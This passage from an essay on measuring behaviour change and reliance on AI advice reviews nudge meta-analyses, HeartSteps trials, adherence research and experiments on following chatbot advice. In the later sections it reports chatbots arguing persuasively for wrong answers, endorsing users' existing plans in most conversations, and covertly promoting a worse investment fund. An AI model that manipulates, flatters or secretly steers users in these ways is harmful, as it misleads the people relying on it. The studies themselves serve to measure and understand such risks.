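In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data to correct for journals' preference for positive findings over null ones. The exact strength of this preference is unknown, so they averaged across several statistical models of it. They estimated an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.00 to 0.14. At 0.04, the average person who received a nudge would score better on the measured outcome than about 52% of people who did not.

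Maier and colleagues found that effects varied widely in almost every domain, so a few nudges could work well while most do little. Their correction for publication bias also depends on assumptions about unpublished studies. DellaVigna and Linos (2022) avoided much of that problem by obtaining all the trials, published or not, from two large nudge units in the United States. Across 126 trials, nudges raised take-up of the desired behaviour by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. This suggests that nudges have a real but small effect on what people choose, but it doesn't show how much the people who received them benefited, if at all.

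### A random draw before every prompt

An ordinary randomised trial can show whether an app works overall, but not which of its hundreds of prompts helped, or when. In *Micro-Randomized Trials*, Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues proposed randomising each prompt separately. Their example is HeartSteps, a phone app that works with an activity-tracking wristband to encourage inactive adults to walk.

HeartSteps can send a suggestion at five points in the day, such as lunchtime or the evening commute. At each point, the phone first checks whether the person is available, which rules out anyone who is driving, already walking or has pressed the snooze button. If the person is available, the software makes a random draw. Under the original plan, 40% of draws would produce a suggestion, or about two a day. The wristband then counts steps over a short window, which the researchers first planned as 60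 minutes and later set at 30. Over six weeks, each person goes through up to 210 of these decision points. The effect of a suggestion is

average steps after a suggestion − average steps after no suggestion,

counting only the moments when people were available.

The moments without a suggestion provide the kind of baseline that Boos and colleagues wanted for robots. Each person has moments with and without a suggestion, so the trial can detect small effects with few participants. Klasnja and colleagues calculated that 43 people would be enough to detect an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, even if they were available only half the time.

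The first trial had 44 participants. A suggestion of any kind added 35 steps to an average of 253, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Suggestions to go for a walk added 59 steps on average. They added 271 at the start of the trial, more than doubling the count, but the effect shrank over the weeks. Suggestions to break up long periods of sitting had no detectable effect. *Daily motivational text messages to promote physical activity*, a micro-randomised trial with 93 students, also found that an initial increase in steps faded.

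Fifty-nine steps is about half a minute of walking. Five successful prompts a day would add roughly 300 steps towards a goal of 10,000. The half-hour count also can't show whether someone took their evening walk early. Klasnja and colleagues recommend looking for delayed effects, some of which may be good. A person might ignore a suggestion to walk to a salad bar and then go there the next day without a prompt.

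Behaviour-change researchers distinguish between a proximal outcome, such as the step count after a suggestion, and a distal outcome, which is the lasting change it should contribute to. In HeartSteps, both are amounts of walking, but in other programs they can be quite different. d3center's *What is the relationship between the proximal and distal outcomes* gives the example of a relaxation exercise for someone trying to quit smoking. The proximal outcome is stress over the next two hours, and the distal outcome is how long the person goes before relapsing. A micro-randomised trial can show that the exercise reduces stress. But everyone in the trial has the app, so finding out whether the app as a whole delays relapse requires another trial, with a comparison group that doesn't have it.

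Availability again raises the problem of who is counted. People who find HeartSteps annoying can keep snoozing it, and the comparison excludes them while they do. Klasnja and colleagues therefore advise researchers to estimate the effect at each stage of the trial and to study who stops being available. Later analyses can narrow the group further. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* uses data from ten participants in a year-long HeartSteps trial, selected partly because less than 40% of their data was missing. The model needed fairly complete data, but people who had lost interest in the app were probably the least likely to qualify.

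### Learning from the next half hour

In the first HeartSteps trial, the chance of a suggestion stayed the same throughout. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) presents a second version that learns when to send one. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a reward after each and shifts towards the actions that earn more. The reward was the logarithm of the person's step count over the next 30 minutes. On that scale, going from 100 steps to 200 raises the reward as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

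A short window suits this kind of learning because it produces many rewards, each soon after a single decision. The algorithm made five decisions a day for 90 days, or 450 per person. The participants had raised blood pressure, but a single reading at the end of the trial would not have shown which of those decisions had helped. The algorithm also has to learn quickly, since people soon lose interest in an app that sends unhelpful prompts.

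Liao and colleagues saw a danger in looking only half an hour ahead. A prompt tends to increase walking now and make later prompts less effective, so an algorithm that ignores the future may send too many. They gave each person a running dosage score, X. At every decision point, the software updates it:

X(new) = 0.95 × X(old) + 1 if the person has received a prompt since the last decision point,

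X(new) = 0.95 × X(old) if not.

Constant prompting pushes the dosage score towards 20, and a day without prompts lowers it by about 23%. Using data from the first trial, Liao and colleagues estimated how much a prompt reduces future reward at each dosage. The software uses what it has learned about the person so far to calculate the probability that the immediate gain from a prompt exceeds this reduction. It sends a prompt with that probability, within limits that keep some randomness in every decision so that researchers can analyse the data afterwards.

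This is a careful solution, but it measures the burden of prompts only in lost steps, so it leaves out irritation that doesn't reduce how much someone walks.

Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* that the HeartSteps team has since changed the reward that the latest versions of its software optimise and removed suggestions that did not work, with people analysing the data between deployments. They note that the reward could reflect how people feel about physical activity, or their engagement with the app. Including people's feelings might capture some of the irritation that step counts miss. Rewarding engagement would train the software to increase its own use, which is worth doing only if more use leads to more walking or some other benefit.

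### Is behaviour the right test?

Klasnja, Consolvo and Pratt (2011) argued in *How to evaluate technologies for health behavior change in HCI research* that researchers were asking for proof of behaviour change too early. They were writing for people who invent new kinds of technology and often have only a prototype to test. They thought it was often infeasible to show that an early design changes behaviour, and that other researchers could learn from the design without such proof. They proposed testing whether the design's particular strategy works and studying closely how people experience it. For a food diary, that could mean finding out whether people keep it up, what they notice about their eating and why they stop.

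However, these measures may be even further from health than behaviour is. People can enjoy keeping a food diary without changing what they eat. The proposal is easier to defend as advice about timing, with early studies examining why a design might work and later trials testing whether it does. Klasnja's own work followed that order. According to *Using Health Concept Surveying to Elicit Usable Evidence*, he and his colleagues later called for evidence about what effects these technologies cause and how those effects vary between people and settings, which micro-randomised trials can help provide.

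Other critics worry about programs that change behaviour for the worse. In *Persuasive Backfiring*, Stibe and Cugelman (2016) use the title phrase for programs that trigger the opposite of what their designers intended, or that achieve their goal but cause harmful side effects. One of their cases is a questionnaire that showed students how their drinking compared with the average. Heavy drinkers felt encouraged to cut down, but the comparison implied that light drinkers should drink more. If half the students cut out four drinks a week and the other half added one, average drinking would fall by one and a half drinks a week. The program would look like a success even though half the students were drinking more.

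In another case, software tracked patients' eyes as they read medical documents and offered help when they lingered. Patients with low health literacy read slowly, so they got constant offers of help, which annoyed them and left them understanding less than the comparison group.

Stibe and Cugelman collected their cases by asking academic and professional networks for examples, and kept 30 of the 47 responses. Some cases came from personal experience, and some of the programs involved no software. The collection shows how programs can backfire but not how often they do. Stibe and Cugelman suspect that good figures on this would be hard to get, because researchers who report a harmful program risk embarrassment and loss of funding. That could partly explain why Aldenaini and colleagues found only four failures.

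In the 2025 workshop paper *Designing to Minimise Rather than Maximise Dependence on Behaviour Change Technologies*, Alberts objects that apps define success by what devices can record. A step count is a poor guide to the health of someone who can't walk far, and it leaves out whatever else a person may have to neglect to reach the target. Alberts also criticises notifications that guilt lapsed users into complying by calling them lazy or showing them an offended virtual character.

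Alberts would rather apps taught people skills they can apply on their own, in which case falling app use may be a sign of success. Few designers seem to aim for this. Alberts and two colleagues had earlier reviewed 15 papers that applied self-determination theory, a psychological theory of motivation, to behaviour change. In 11 of them, the aim was to make people want to use the app rather than value the behaviour itself.

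But use also falls when people give up, so researchers who adopt this standard have to follow people after they leave. The standard also suits exercise better than chronic illness, since someone with diabetes who stops logging their blood sugar may be in danger. Alberts acknowledges practical obstacles, including the cost of richer measures and business models that depend on continued use. The paper contains no new experiment, but none is needed to show that a count of active users can't distinguish people who have become independent from people who have given up.

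### From compliance to concordance

In the 1970s, medical researchers used "compliance" for the extent to which a patient's behaviour matched medical advice. Critics objected that the word implied patients should obey orders, and many researchers switched to "adherence". In 2003, the World Health Organization defined adherence as the extent to which a patient's behaviour matches recommendations agreed with the provider. The Royal Pharmaceutical Society of Great Britain had promoted another term, "concordance", in the 1990s. It describes a consultation in which doctor and patient reach a shared decision that respects the patient's beliefs. A patient who understands a treatment and decides against it may have had a concordant consultation but would still count as non-compliant.

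The terminology has changed much more than the measurements. Researchers still count leftover pills, check how often patients collect their prescriptions or fit bottles with caps that record each opening. A common measure is the proportion of days covered, which is the share of days in a period when a patient had medicine available. Studies often classify patients as adherent if this proportion is at least 80%. Researchers can't tell from these measures whether the patient agreed to the treatment. To measure concordance, they would need evidence about the consultation, such as a recording or the patient's account of it.

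Medicine also has unusually clear evidence that following advice is different from benefiting from it. Simpson and colleagues (2006) combined 21 studies of adherence and mortality. Among patients on effective drugs, those who took them reliably had about 45% lower odds of dying than those who did not. The difference was almost the same among patients on a placebo, probably because people who follow instructions differ in other ways that protect them, such as taking better care of themselves. Among patients on drugs that turned out to be harmful, those who took them reliably had nearly three times the odds of dying, although that estimate is imprecise.

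The placebo result is also a reason for caution with app data. If the most active users of a walking app are healthier than those who rarely open it, they may have been healthier or better organised before they installed it.

### When users choose the goal

Defenders of behaviour as a measure can reply that users often chose the goal themselves. If someone installs an app to walk more, and walks more than they would have without it, the app has given them what they wanted. Researchers would be presumptuous to demand further proof that walking is good for that person. Fogg's early definition of persuasive computers allowed for users who choose their own goals. In the year-long HeartSteps II trial, according to *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, participants use the app to set their own activity goals and plan how they will be active.

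This is the strongest defence of measuring behaviour, and it makes the measure easier to justify in these studies than for the bank's chatbot, whose users had come to ask about a debit card. But it doesn't justify counting how often people use an app, since few people install one just to use it. Wanting to walk more also doesn't mean agreeing to guilt-inducing reminders. And the goal may not really be the user's own if it came from an employer's wellness scheme or was a default of 10,000 steps that they never changed.

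People's goals also change. Someone who sets a target in January may have an injury or a new baby by June, and an app that still holds them to that target is no longer helping them toward a goal they would choose. HeartSteps II includes an end-of-year interview with each participant, which would be a good time to ask whether they would set the same goal again.

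## When does following advice show good judgment?

A doctor who asks a diagnostic program about a scan has chosen the goal, like someone who installs an app to walk more. The doctor wants the right diagnosis, and researchers who study such decisions can often find out what it was and then judge the advice separately from whether anyone followed it. For years, most did not make this distinction. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) observe in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that earlier research mainly tried to increase how much AI advice people accept, under names such as trust, utilisation and compliance.

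Researchers have treated compliance as success partly because they often assumed the advice was perfect, in which case more acceptance is always better. In other cases the adviser had its own interests, such as selling the financial products that earned the biggest bonus. People who design systems for that purpose have little reason to help customers tell good advice from bad.

### Agreement rate, switch rate and weight of advice

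The agreement rate is the share of a person's final answers that match the AI's. It includes answers the person would have given anyway. If a doctor and an AI independently agree on 80 scans out of 100, and the doctor ignores the AI on the other 20, the agreement rate is 80% even though the AI changed none of the doctor's answers.

The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements between the person and the AI in which the person then adopts the AI's answer. This doctor's switch rate is 0%. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports both rates, but bases its measure of appropriate reliance only on initial disagreements, because the other cases don't clearly show reliance.

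For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

(final − initial) / (advice − initial).

Suppose someone values a house at £200,000, hears an AI estimate of £300,000 and settles on £250,000. The weight of advice is 50,000 / 100,000, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The weight is 0.5 whatever the house sells for. If it sells for £290,000, the advice has cut the person's error from £90,000 to £40,000. If it sells for £210,000, the advice has increased the error from £10,000 to £40,000.

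Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI when they should. Eight of these also reported agreement rates, and eight reported switch rates. They point out that neither rate shows whether the reliance was appropriate, and they excluded studies that measured only these rates.

### Alarms and silence

Researchers who study alarms use "compliance" and "reliance" more narrowly. In Joachim Meyer's work on hazard warnings, an operator complies by acting when the alarm sounds, and relies on the system by not acting while it is silent. For example, a nurse complies with a heart monitor by running to the bed when it beeps, and relies on it by staying with another patient while it is quiet.

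The distinction between compliance and reliance is useful because different faults reduce each one. Nurses who hear many false alarms tend to respond more slowly or not at all, while those whose monitor has missed an emergency have reason to check on patients even when it is quiet. The separation isn't perfect, though. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found in 2007 that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses seemed to reduce only reliance.

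Most AI researchers now use "reliance" in the broader sense, but their experiments usually show a recommendation on every question, so participants never get the chance to rely on the absence of one, as people often could in practice. If a program that checks prescriptions fails to flag a dangerous combination and the pharmacist hands over the tablets, the pharmacist has relied on the program without complying with any request, so a compliance rate would not count this reliance.

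### Does compliance show trust?

Robotics researchers often treat compliance as a sign of trust. To test this, Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024), in *More Than Trust*, asked people why they would comply with a robot, and avoided mentioning trust. In the first of three scenarios, a fire alarm sounds and a robot asks the person to follow it. In the second, a robot tells the person to put a driving licence or other identification on its back. In the third, a robot says that a cleaning robot has malfunctioned and asks the person to unplug its internet cable.

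In one of their three small studies, 50 people considered these scenarios online. Ninety-four per cent said they would follow the robot in the fire, 26% would hand over identification and 32% would unplug the cable. Many of the reasons they gave had little to do with trust. One person who would follow the robot had no idea where else to go, and wrote "my only option is to follow". In another study, 46 people watched videos of robots, and some made up a purpose for the robot that justified doing what it asked.

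Weerawardhana and colleagues argue, drawing on earlier work on automation, that compliance indicates trust only if people feel they are taking a risk and have a choice. In the fire, people felt at risk but saw little choice. With the cable, they had a choice but didn't seem to feel much risk. Only the request for identification clearly involved risk and choice, and most people in both studies refused it.

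This casts some doubt on the evacuation experiment in which every participant followed the robot. The experimenters asked participants afterwards whether using the robot meant that they trusted it, which may have suggested the answer. But those participants were in a real corridor and could have left by another exit, whereas people in the 2024 studies only said what they would do. The 2024 answers offer another explanation for why everyone followed the robot, but they don't rule out trust.

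Weerawardhana and colleagues also recommend ways to increase compliance. When safety depends on a quick response, they suggest it may be expedient to pressure people so that they feel they have no choice. But by the paper's own reasoning, compliance under that pressure would be worthless as a measure of trust.

Asking people directly doesn't settle this either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they trusted and would rely on an AI system followed its recommendations more often, but the correlation was moderate (0.425), with stated attitudes accounting for about 18% of the variation in how often people agreed with the system.

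### Separating right advice from wrong

Schemmer and colleagues propose two measures that take the quality of the advice into account. Each participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer and then answers again. The researchers set aside the cases where the two agreed at first, and calculate:

- among cases where the person starts wrong and the AI is right, the share in which the person switches;
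- among cases where the person starts right and the AI is wrong, the share in which the person holds firm.

They call the first share relative AI reliance and the second relative self-reliance. A perfect score is 100% on both.

A hypothetical example shows how these measures can lead to the opposite conclusion from the switch rate. People answer yes-or-no questions with the help of an AI, using one of two interfaces. With each interface, the person and the AI initially disagree in 100 cases. The AI is right in 60 of them and the person in the other 40.

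| | Interface X | Interface Y |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the AI when it is right (60 cases) | 54 | 45 |
| Follow the AI when it is wrong (40 cases) | 36 | 10 |
| Switch rate | 90% | 55% |
| Switch to right advice | 90% | 75% |
| Hold firm against wrong advice | 10% | 75% |
| Right final answers | 58 | 75 |

People using X follow 90% of the advice whether it is right or wrong, so they show no ability to tell good advice from bad. They would have got two more answers right by copying the AI every time. Y's users miss nine right answers that X's users accept, but avoid 26 of the mistakes X's users make.

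Y's users also get more answers right than the AI would alone (60) or than they would without it (40). Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for this result, where a person with AI advice is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone.

Y's advantage depends on how often the AI is right. If people kept switching and holding firm at the same rates, X would produce more right answers once the AI was right in more than about 81% of disagreements. At 95%, X would give 86 right answers and Y would still give 75. So as systems improve, a design that encourages people to accept everything can come to produce more right answers, even though its users' judgment hasn't improved.

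People usually can't score perfectly on both measures, because some of an AI's errors are impossible for them to detect. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore compares people with the best result that anyone could get by combining their own prediction with the AI's. Someone who accepts an error they couldn't have detected from the available information hasn't shown poor judgment.

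### What explanations change

Many researchers expected explanations to help people notice when an AI was wrong. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 online workers, who judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the workers, so each could catch some of the other's mistakes.

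On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the AI didn't raise accuracy, which was 88%. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer helped people when the AI was right and misled them when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations seemed to help a little even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes there were easy to spot.

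Schemmer and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they asked 200 people to identify fake hotel reviews. Highlighting influential words increased the share who switched to the advice when it was right from 30% to 39%, while the share who kept their own answer when the advice was wrong fell from 72% to 69%. They conclude that the explanations did more than increase reliance in general, because the fall was not statistically significant. But with this many participants, the true fall could have been as large as the 9-point gain. Accuracy also stayed close to what people achieved alone.

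In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people shown explanations that used examples were more likely to switch to correct advice than people shown explanations that highlighted features of the case. They were also less likely to keep their own answer when the advice was wrong than people who saw no explanation.

Language models write fluent explanations for almost any answer, including wrong ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. Its answers came from GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, and half of them were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

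| Theta's answer came with | Agreement when right | Agreement when wrong | Overall agreement | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 67% | 78% | 73% | 45% |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% | 81% | 48% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 71% | 53% |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 78% | 52% |

The two overall columns are simple averages, since each person saw right and wrong answers equally often. Sources without an explanation produced the lowest agreement and the highest accuracy. A researcher who measured success by agreement would have chosen the explanation and rejected the design that produced the highest accuracy.

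The experimenters had picked questions that most people get wrong, which is probably why people agreed with Theta's wrong answers more often than its right ones when they saw nothing else. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. Some explanations contradicted themselves. One, for example, claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures that put the share at about half. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers that had a self-contradictory explanation, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. So some participants did read closely enough to catch a mistake, but wrong explanations were harder to spot when they were consistent.

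*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how a combined score can hide this problem. Explanations increased the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that they overrode fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could be chance. The combined score for appropriate reliance still rose, because following more advice improves the average when most of the advice is right. But the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, since they had much the same effect on how often people followed each kind.

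### Making people think first

Another approach is to make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. In two designs, people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. In three others, they had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first.

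When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove, people using the simple designs followed it 64% of the time and chose the right ingredient 8% of the time. With the think-first designs, they followed it 48% of the time and were right 27% of the time. People without AI were right on 49% of the same questions, so the wrong suggestions still made people much less accurate, even with the think-first designs.

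Across all questions, people picked the right ingredient 56% of the time with the simple designs, 57% with the think-first designs and 42% without AI. A 19-point improvement on a quarter of the questions should have raised the total by almost 5 points. The total rose by only one point, so people using the think-first designs must have done worse when the AI was right, presumably because they rejected more good suggestions.

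Users rated the think-first designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They rated these designs slightly lower for trust and for wanting to use the system often, though those two differences could be due to chance. People who reported more trust in the AI were more likely to follow its wrong suggestions about which ingredient to remove, but no more likely to follow its correct ones. A company that chose its design by user ratings might well pick one that causes people to make more mistakes.

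The benefits were also uneven. On the full task, which included choosing a replacement, accuracy when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Among other people it rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies the approach to AI-assisted writing, cautions that too much disruption can reduce performance.

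Raees and Papangelis list think-first designs and second opinions among the few methods that have improved appropriate reliance. But in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed, people answered before they saw the AI's advice. Researchers need that first answer to calculate who switched to the AI's advice and who kept their own answer, yet asking for it is one of Buçinca and colleagues' three ways of making people think. Most experiments on appropriate reliance may therefore make people look more careful than they are with an ordinary chatbot, which answers before they have settled on an answer of their own.

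### When the adviser argues back

A chatbot can also answer objections. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered 30 questions about physics, probability and similar subjects, then discussed five of them with a language model. The first of four experiments used GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, the model's answer was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the student's group. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation.

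In the fifth conversation, which was the test, the model argued against the student's first answer in every group and was right about half the time. Students adopted its answer in 95% of cases if it had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. They had been unsure about these questions to begin with, which makes people easier to sway. Even so, 61% is higher than chance switching would explain, and the students in that group knew the model had been wrong in all four earlier conversations.

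Across the three groups, average confidence on this question rose from 21% before the conversation to 76% afterwards. Accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

In a study by Jones and colleagues, people followed consistently right models more often than consistently wrong ones only when they received feedback. Those who learned the correct answers followed the right models 67% of the time and the wrong ones 21%. Without feedback, people followed the right models 38% of the time and the wrong ones 48%. The paper describes these figures as trust, but they measure how often people adopted the model's answer.

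Outside an experiment, people are often in the same position as participants who got no feedback. They usually ask a chatbot about things they don't know. The results of dietary or career advice may take months to appear, and when someone fails to get a job, the chatbot's advice is only one of many possible causes.

Reliance is also harder to measure in conversation. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that a language model's output may support both options or recommend neither. A user may accept the reasoning and reject the recommendation, or the reverse. Someone who drafts a letter with a chatbot over ten messages never gives a separate first answer, so researchers can't calculate a switch rate. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking how much of the model's wording people keep and how its influence builds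 over the conversation. These measures better describe how much people use a model, but they don't show whether using it was wise.

### When there is no answer key

All the measures of appropriate reliance require someone to know the right answer. Even when there is one, it may reflect the researchers' priorities. In the meal experiment, the best replacement was whichever scored highest on a formula combining fewer carbohydrates with similar flavour. Someone who would rather keep the rice and eat less of it would count as wrong. The two shares also treat all errors as equally serious, although a doctor who wrongly dismisses a cancer does far more harm than one who orders an unnecessary second scan.

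Researchers have no answer key for many personal and moral questions. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that these questions may have no single correct answer, and instead studies how people choose between AI advisers whose recommendations and values match their own to different degrees. Suppose someone plans to keep their job, and a chatbot persuades them to leave it and care for a parent. An experimenter can check the chatbot's claims about notice periods or the cost of a care home. But to place the decision in either of Schemmer and colleagues' two groups, the experimenter would have to know whether the original plan was a mistake. A panel of advisers could vote on that, but then the person's score would measure agreement with the panel.

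For open-ended uses, Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by its outcome, such as whether the person achieved their goal or how they are doing weeks later. They suggest defining over-reliance as relying on a model and not getting the desired result. This definition doesn't require a known correct answer, but it fails to separate bad judgment from bad luck. A patient who follows sound advice to have an operation that succeeds nine times in ten has not over-relied on that advice if the operation fails.

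## Do people who follow AI advice end up better off?

Even when a personal question has no known right answer, researchers can check later how people are doing. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a study that did this with a representative sample of 2,302 UK adults. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

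Participants chose health, careers or relationships as a topic, answered some questions about it, and then talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The experimenters randomly assigned them to nine conditions. In eight, participants discussed a problem of their own. These eight conditions covered every combination of whether the model's instructions stressed safety, asked for concrete advice, and included the participant's personal details. In the ninth, the control, participants talked about a hobby or interest. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants returned to report whether they had followed the advice and how they were doing.

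Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. The researchers measured well-being with a single score drawn from ten questionnaires on matters such as mood, anxiety, sleep and work. People who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the hobby group straight after the conversation, but by the follow-up the gap had closed and both groups had roughly returned to their starting scores.

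### What a hobby chat can rule out

The control group also received advice, since GPT-4o made about 0.4 suggestions per exchange even in conversations about hobbies. The comparison therefore shows whether advice on a personal problem helps more than a friendly chat with a few tips. It can't show whether either conversation was better than none, because every participant talked to a chatbot.

People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, by 0.11 on the well-being score. But the difference was at least as large in the hobby group (0.17), and the study didn't randomly assign people to follow advice. The followers may have been different from the start, like the patients who took their placebos reliably. Perhaps they were more ready to change something in their lives.

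Even if following advice caused the whole gain of 0.11, the groups discussing a problem had only 16 more followers per 100 people than the hobby group, which would raise their average by about 0.02. The trial could not have detected so small a difference, because its estimate at follow-up ranged from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. The null result is therefore little evidence about whether acting on advice helps people in general, but it makes it unlikely that advice about a serious problem helped people much more than a tip about a hobby.

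Self-report also weakens the measure of compliance. Participants may have misremembered what they did, or said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. The advice may also have matched what they already planned to do. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows how common that could be. Its participants decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, after discussing it with ChatGPT-5.5, with another participant, or with nobody. The chatbot endorsed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, and human advisers did so in 47%.

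Participants rated the chatbot as more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. These differences could be due to chance. If a chatbot endorses what someone already planned to do, that person can truthfully report following its advice, even though the advice changed nothing. This is unlikely to explain all of the 75.6%, because Luettgau and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow advice that surprised them.

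A general well-being score may also miss the benefit of good advice. Someone who gets a mole checked on a chatbot's advice may be no happier three weeks later, and someone who leaves a bad job may feel worse for a while. One 20-minute session with the general public also cannot show what happens to people who consult a chatbot every day or in a crisis. The experimenters also filtered out potentially harmful replies, which about 1% of participants would otherwise have seen.

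The researchers had a model grade how consequential, time-consuming and hard to reverse each piece of advice was. Their most worrying result was that people showed no clear sign of being more reluctant to follow high-stakes advice. More than 60% of participants who received such advice said they had acted on it.

### Does it help if the chatbot knows the user?

Giving GPT-4o the participant's personal details increased both reported compliance and well-being. The rate at which participants reported following its advice rose from 73.6% to 77.7%. Their well-being at follow-up was 0.05 higher than with the versions that lacked the details, but no higher than in the hobby group.

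The extra compliance probably didn't produce the extra benefit. Only about four more people in every 100 followed the advice, so each of them would have had to gain more than a full point on the well-being score to account for that benefit. That is over ten times the difference between followers and everyone else. More plausibly, the personal details made the advice fit better or made talking about a problem less upsetting.

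In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied personalisation over a longer period. 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One version of the chatbot started afresh each day, a second received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third received a profile based on a long survey the participant had filled in beforehand.

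Every day, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that they would act on the chatbot's advice. After the first session, ratings for the two personalised versions were 0.34 and 0.39 points lower than for the plain one. The researchers suggest that people may have found it presumptuous for a chatbot to seem to know them so soon. But the version with a memory had nothing stored on the first day, so its instructions to personalise may have been enough to put people off. Ratings rose over the week in all three groups, fastest in the survey group.

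This result doesn't necessarily contradict the British one, because the two studies measured different things. Participants in the five-day study said whether they would act on the advice, while those in the British study said weeks later whether they had. Akbulut and colleagues didn't ask whether anyone had acted on the advice or whether their relationships had improved, so a rise in the ratings could be a good or a bad sign. They tested for one kind of blind reliance by having participants list uses for a paperclip with help from an assistant that made some physically impossible suggestions. People who had used the personalised chatbots accepted no more of these suggestions than the others did.

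The study also measured a possible harm that compliance rates do not capture. By the end of the week, people were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert. Those who used the plain version or the one with a memory said they had become less comfortable asking other people. The survey group did not show this decline with friends and experts. The study had no group without a chatbot, so it is hard to know how much of the decline the conversations caused.

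### A choice with a right answer

Well-being scores are noisy, and people disagree about what makes a relationship better. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) avoided these problems in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* by designing a choice in which one option pays more whatever happens.

Investors in their online experiment received 100 units of play money in each of six periods, worth a pound for every 400 units. They first decided how much to put into a stock index each time. They then chose between two funds that tracked this same index. Fund A charged 2 units for each purchase and 9% of the final value. Fund B charged 6 units for each purchase and 3% of the final value. With either fund, the investor receives

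(amount invested − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee) × market growth.

Growth is the same for both funds, so it doesn't affect which one pays more. For someone who invests 50 units each time, the rest of the formula comes to 48 × 0.91 = 43.7 with A and 44 × 0.97 = 42.7 with B. For someone who invests 100 units, it comes to 89.2 with A and 91.2 with B. Fund A is better for anyone investing up to 66 units, and B is better for anyone investing more.

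That gives an unusually clear standard of benefit, because a cautious investor and a reckless one should make the same choice, and luck can't turn a bad choice into a good one. But the sums were tiny. By the formula, picking the wrong fund cost someone who invested 100 units each time about six pence on average. People might check advice more carefully if their savings were at risk, since small differences in fees can compound over decades.

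Some investors chose alone, while others first exchanged messages with a chatbot built on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. The experimenters gave the chatbot the fees and the investor's chosen amount, and secretly instructed it to promote one of the two funds, picked at random.

| | No advice | Chatbot promotes better fund | Chatbot promotes worse fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the better fund | 63.7% | 87.2% | 34.4% |
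| Chose the promoted fund | n/a | 87.2% | 65.6% |

The chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of good choices by 23.6 percentage points, and the one that promoted the worse fund cut it by 29.3 points. The second row shows the compliance rate. Both chatbots succeeded by that measure, since about two-thirds or more of people followed each one's recommendation.

Adding a no-advice baseline makes the problem worse here, though it improves many compliance studies. Without advice, 36.3% of investors picked the worse fund. The harmful chatbot raised that share by 29.3 percentage points, while the helpful one raised the share picking the better fund by 23.6 points. Ranking the chatbots by their effect on behaviour would therefore put the harmful one first, although the gap between them could be due to chance.

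The harmful chatbot also had more people it could mislead, since most investors choose well without advice. In net terms, the helpful chatbot changed the decisions of about 65% of those who would otherwise have chosen badly, and the harmful one changed the decisions of about 46% of those who would have chosen well. So people resisted bad advice more than good advice, but not nearly enough to protect them.

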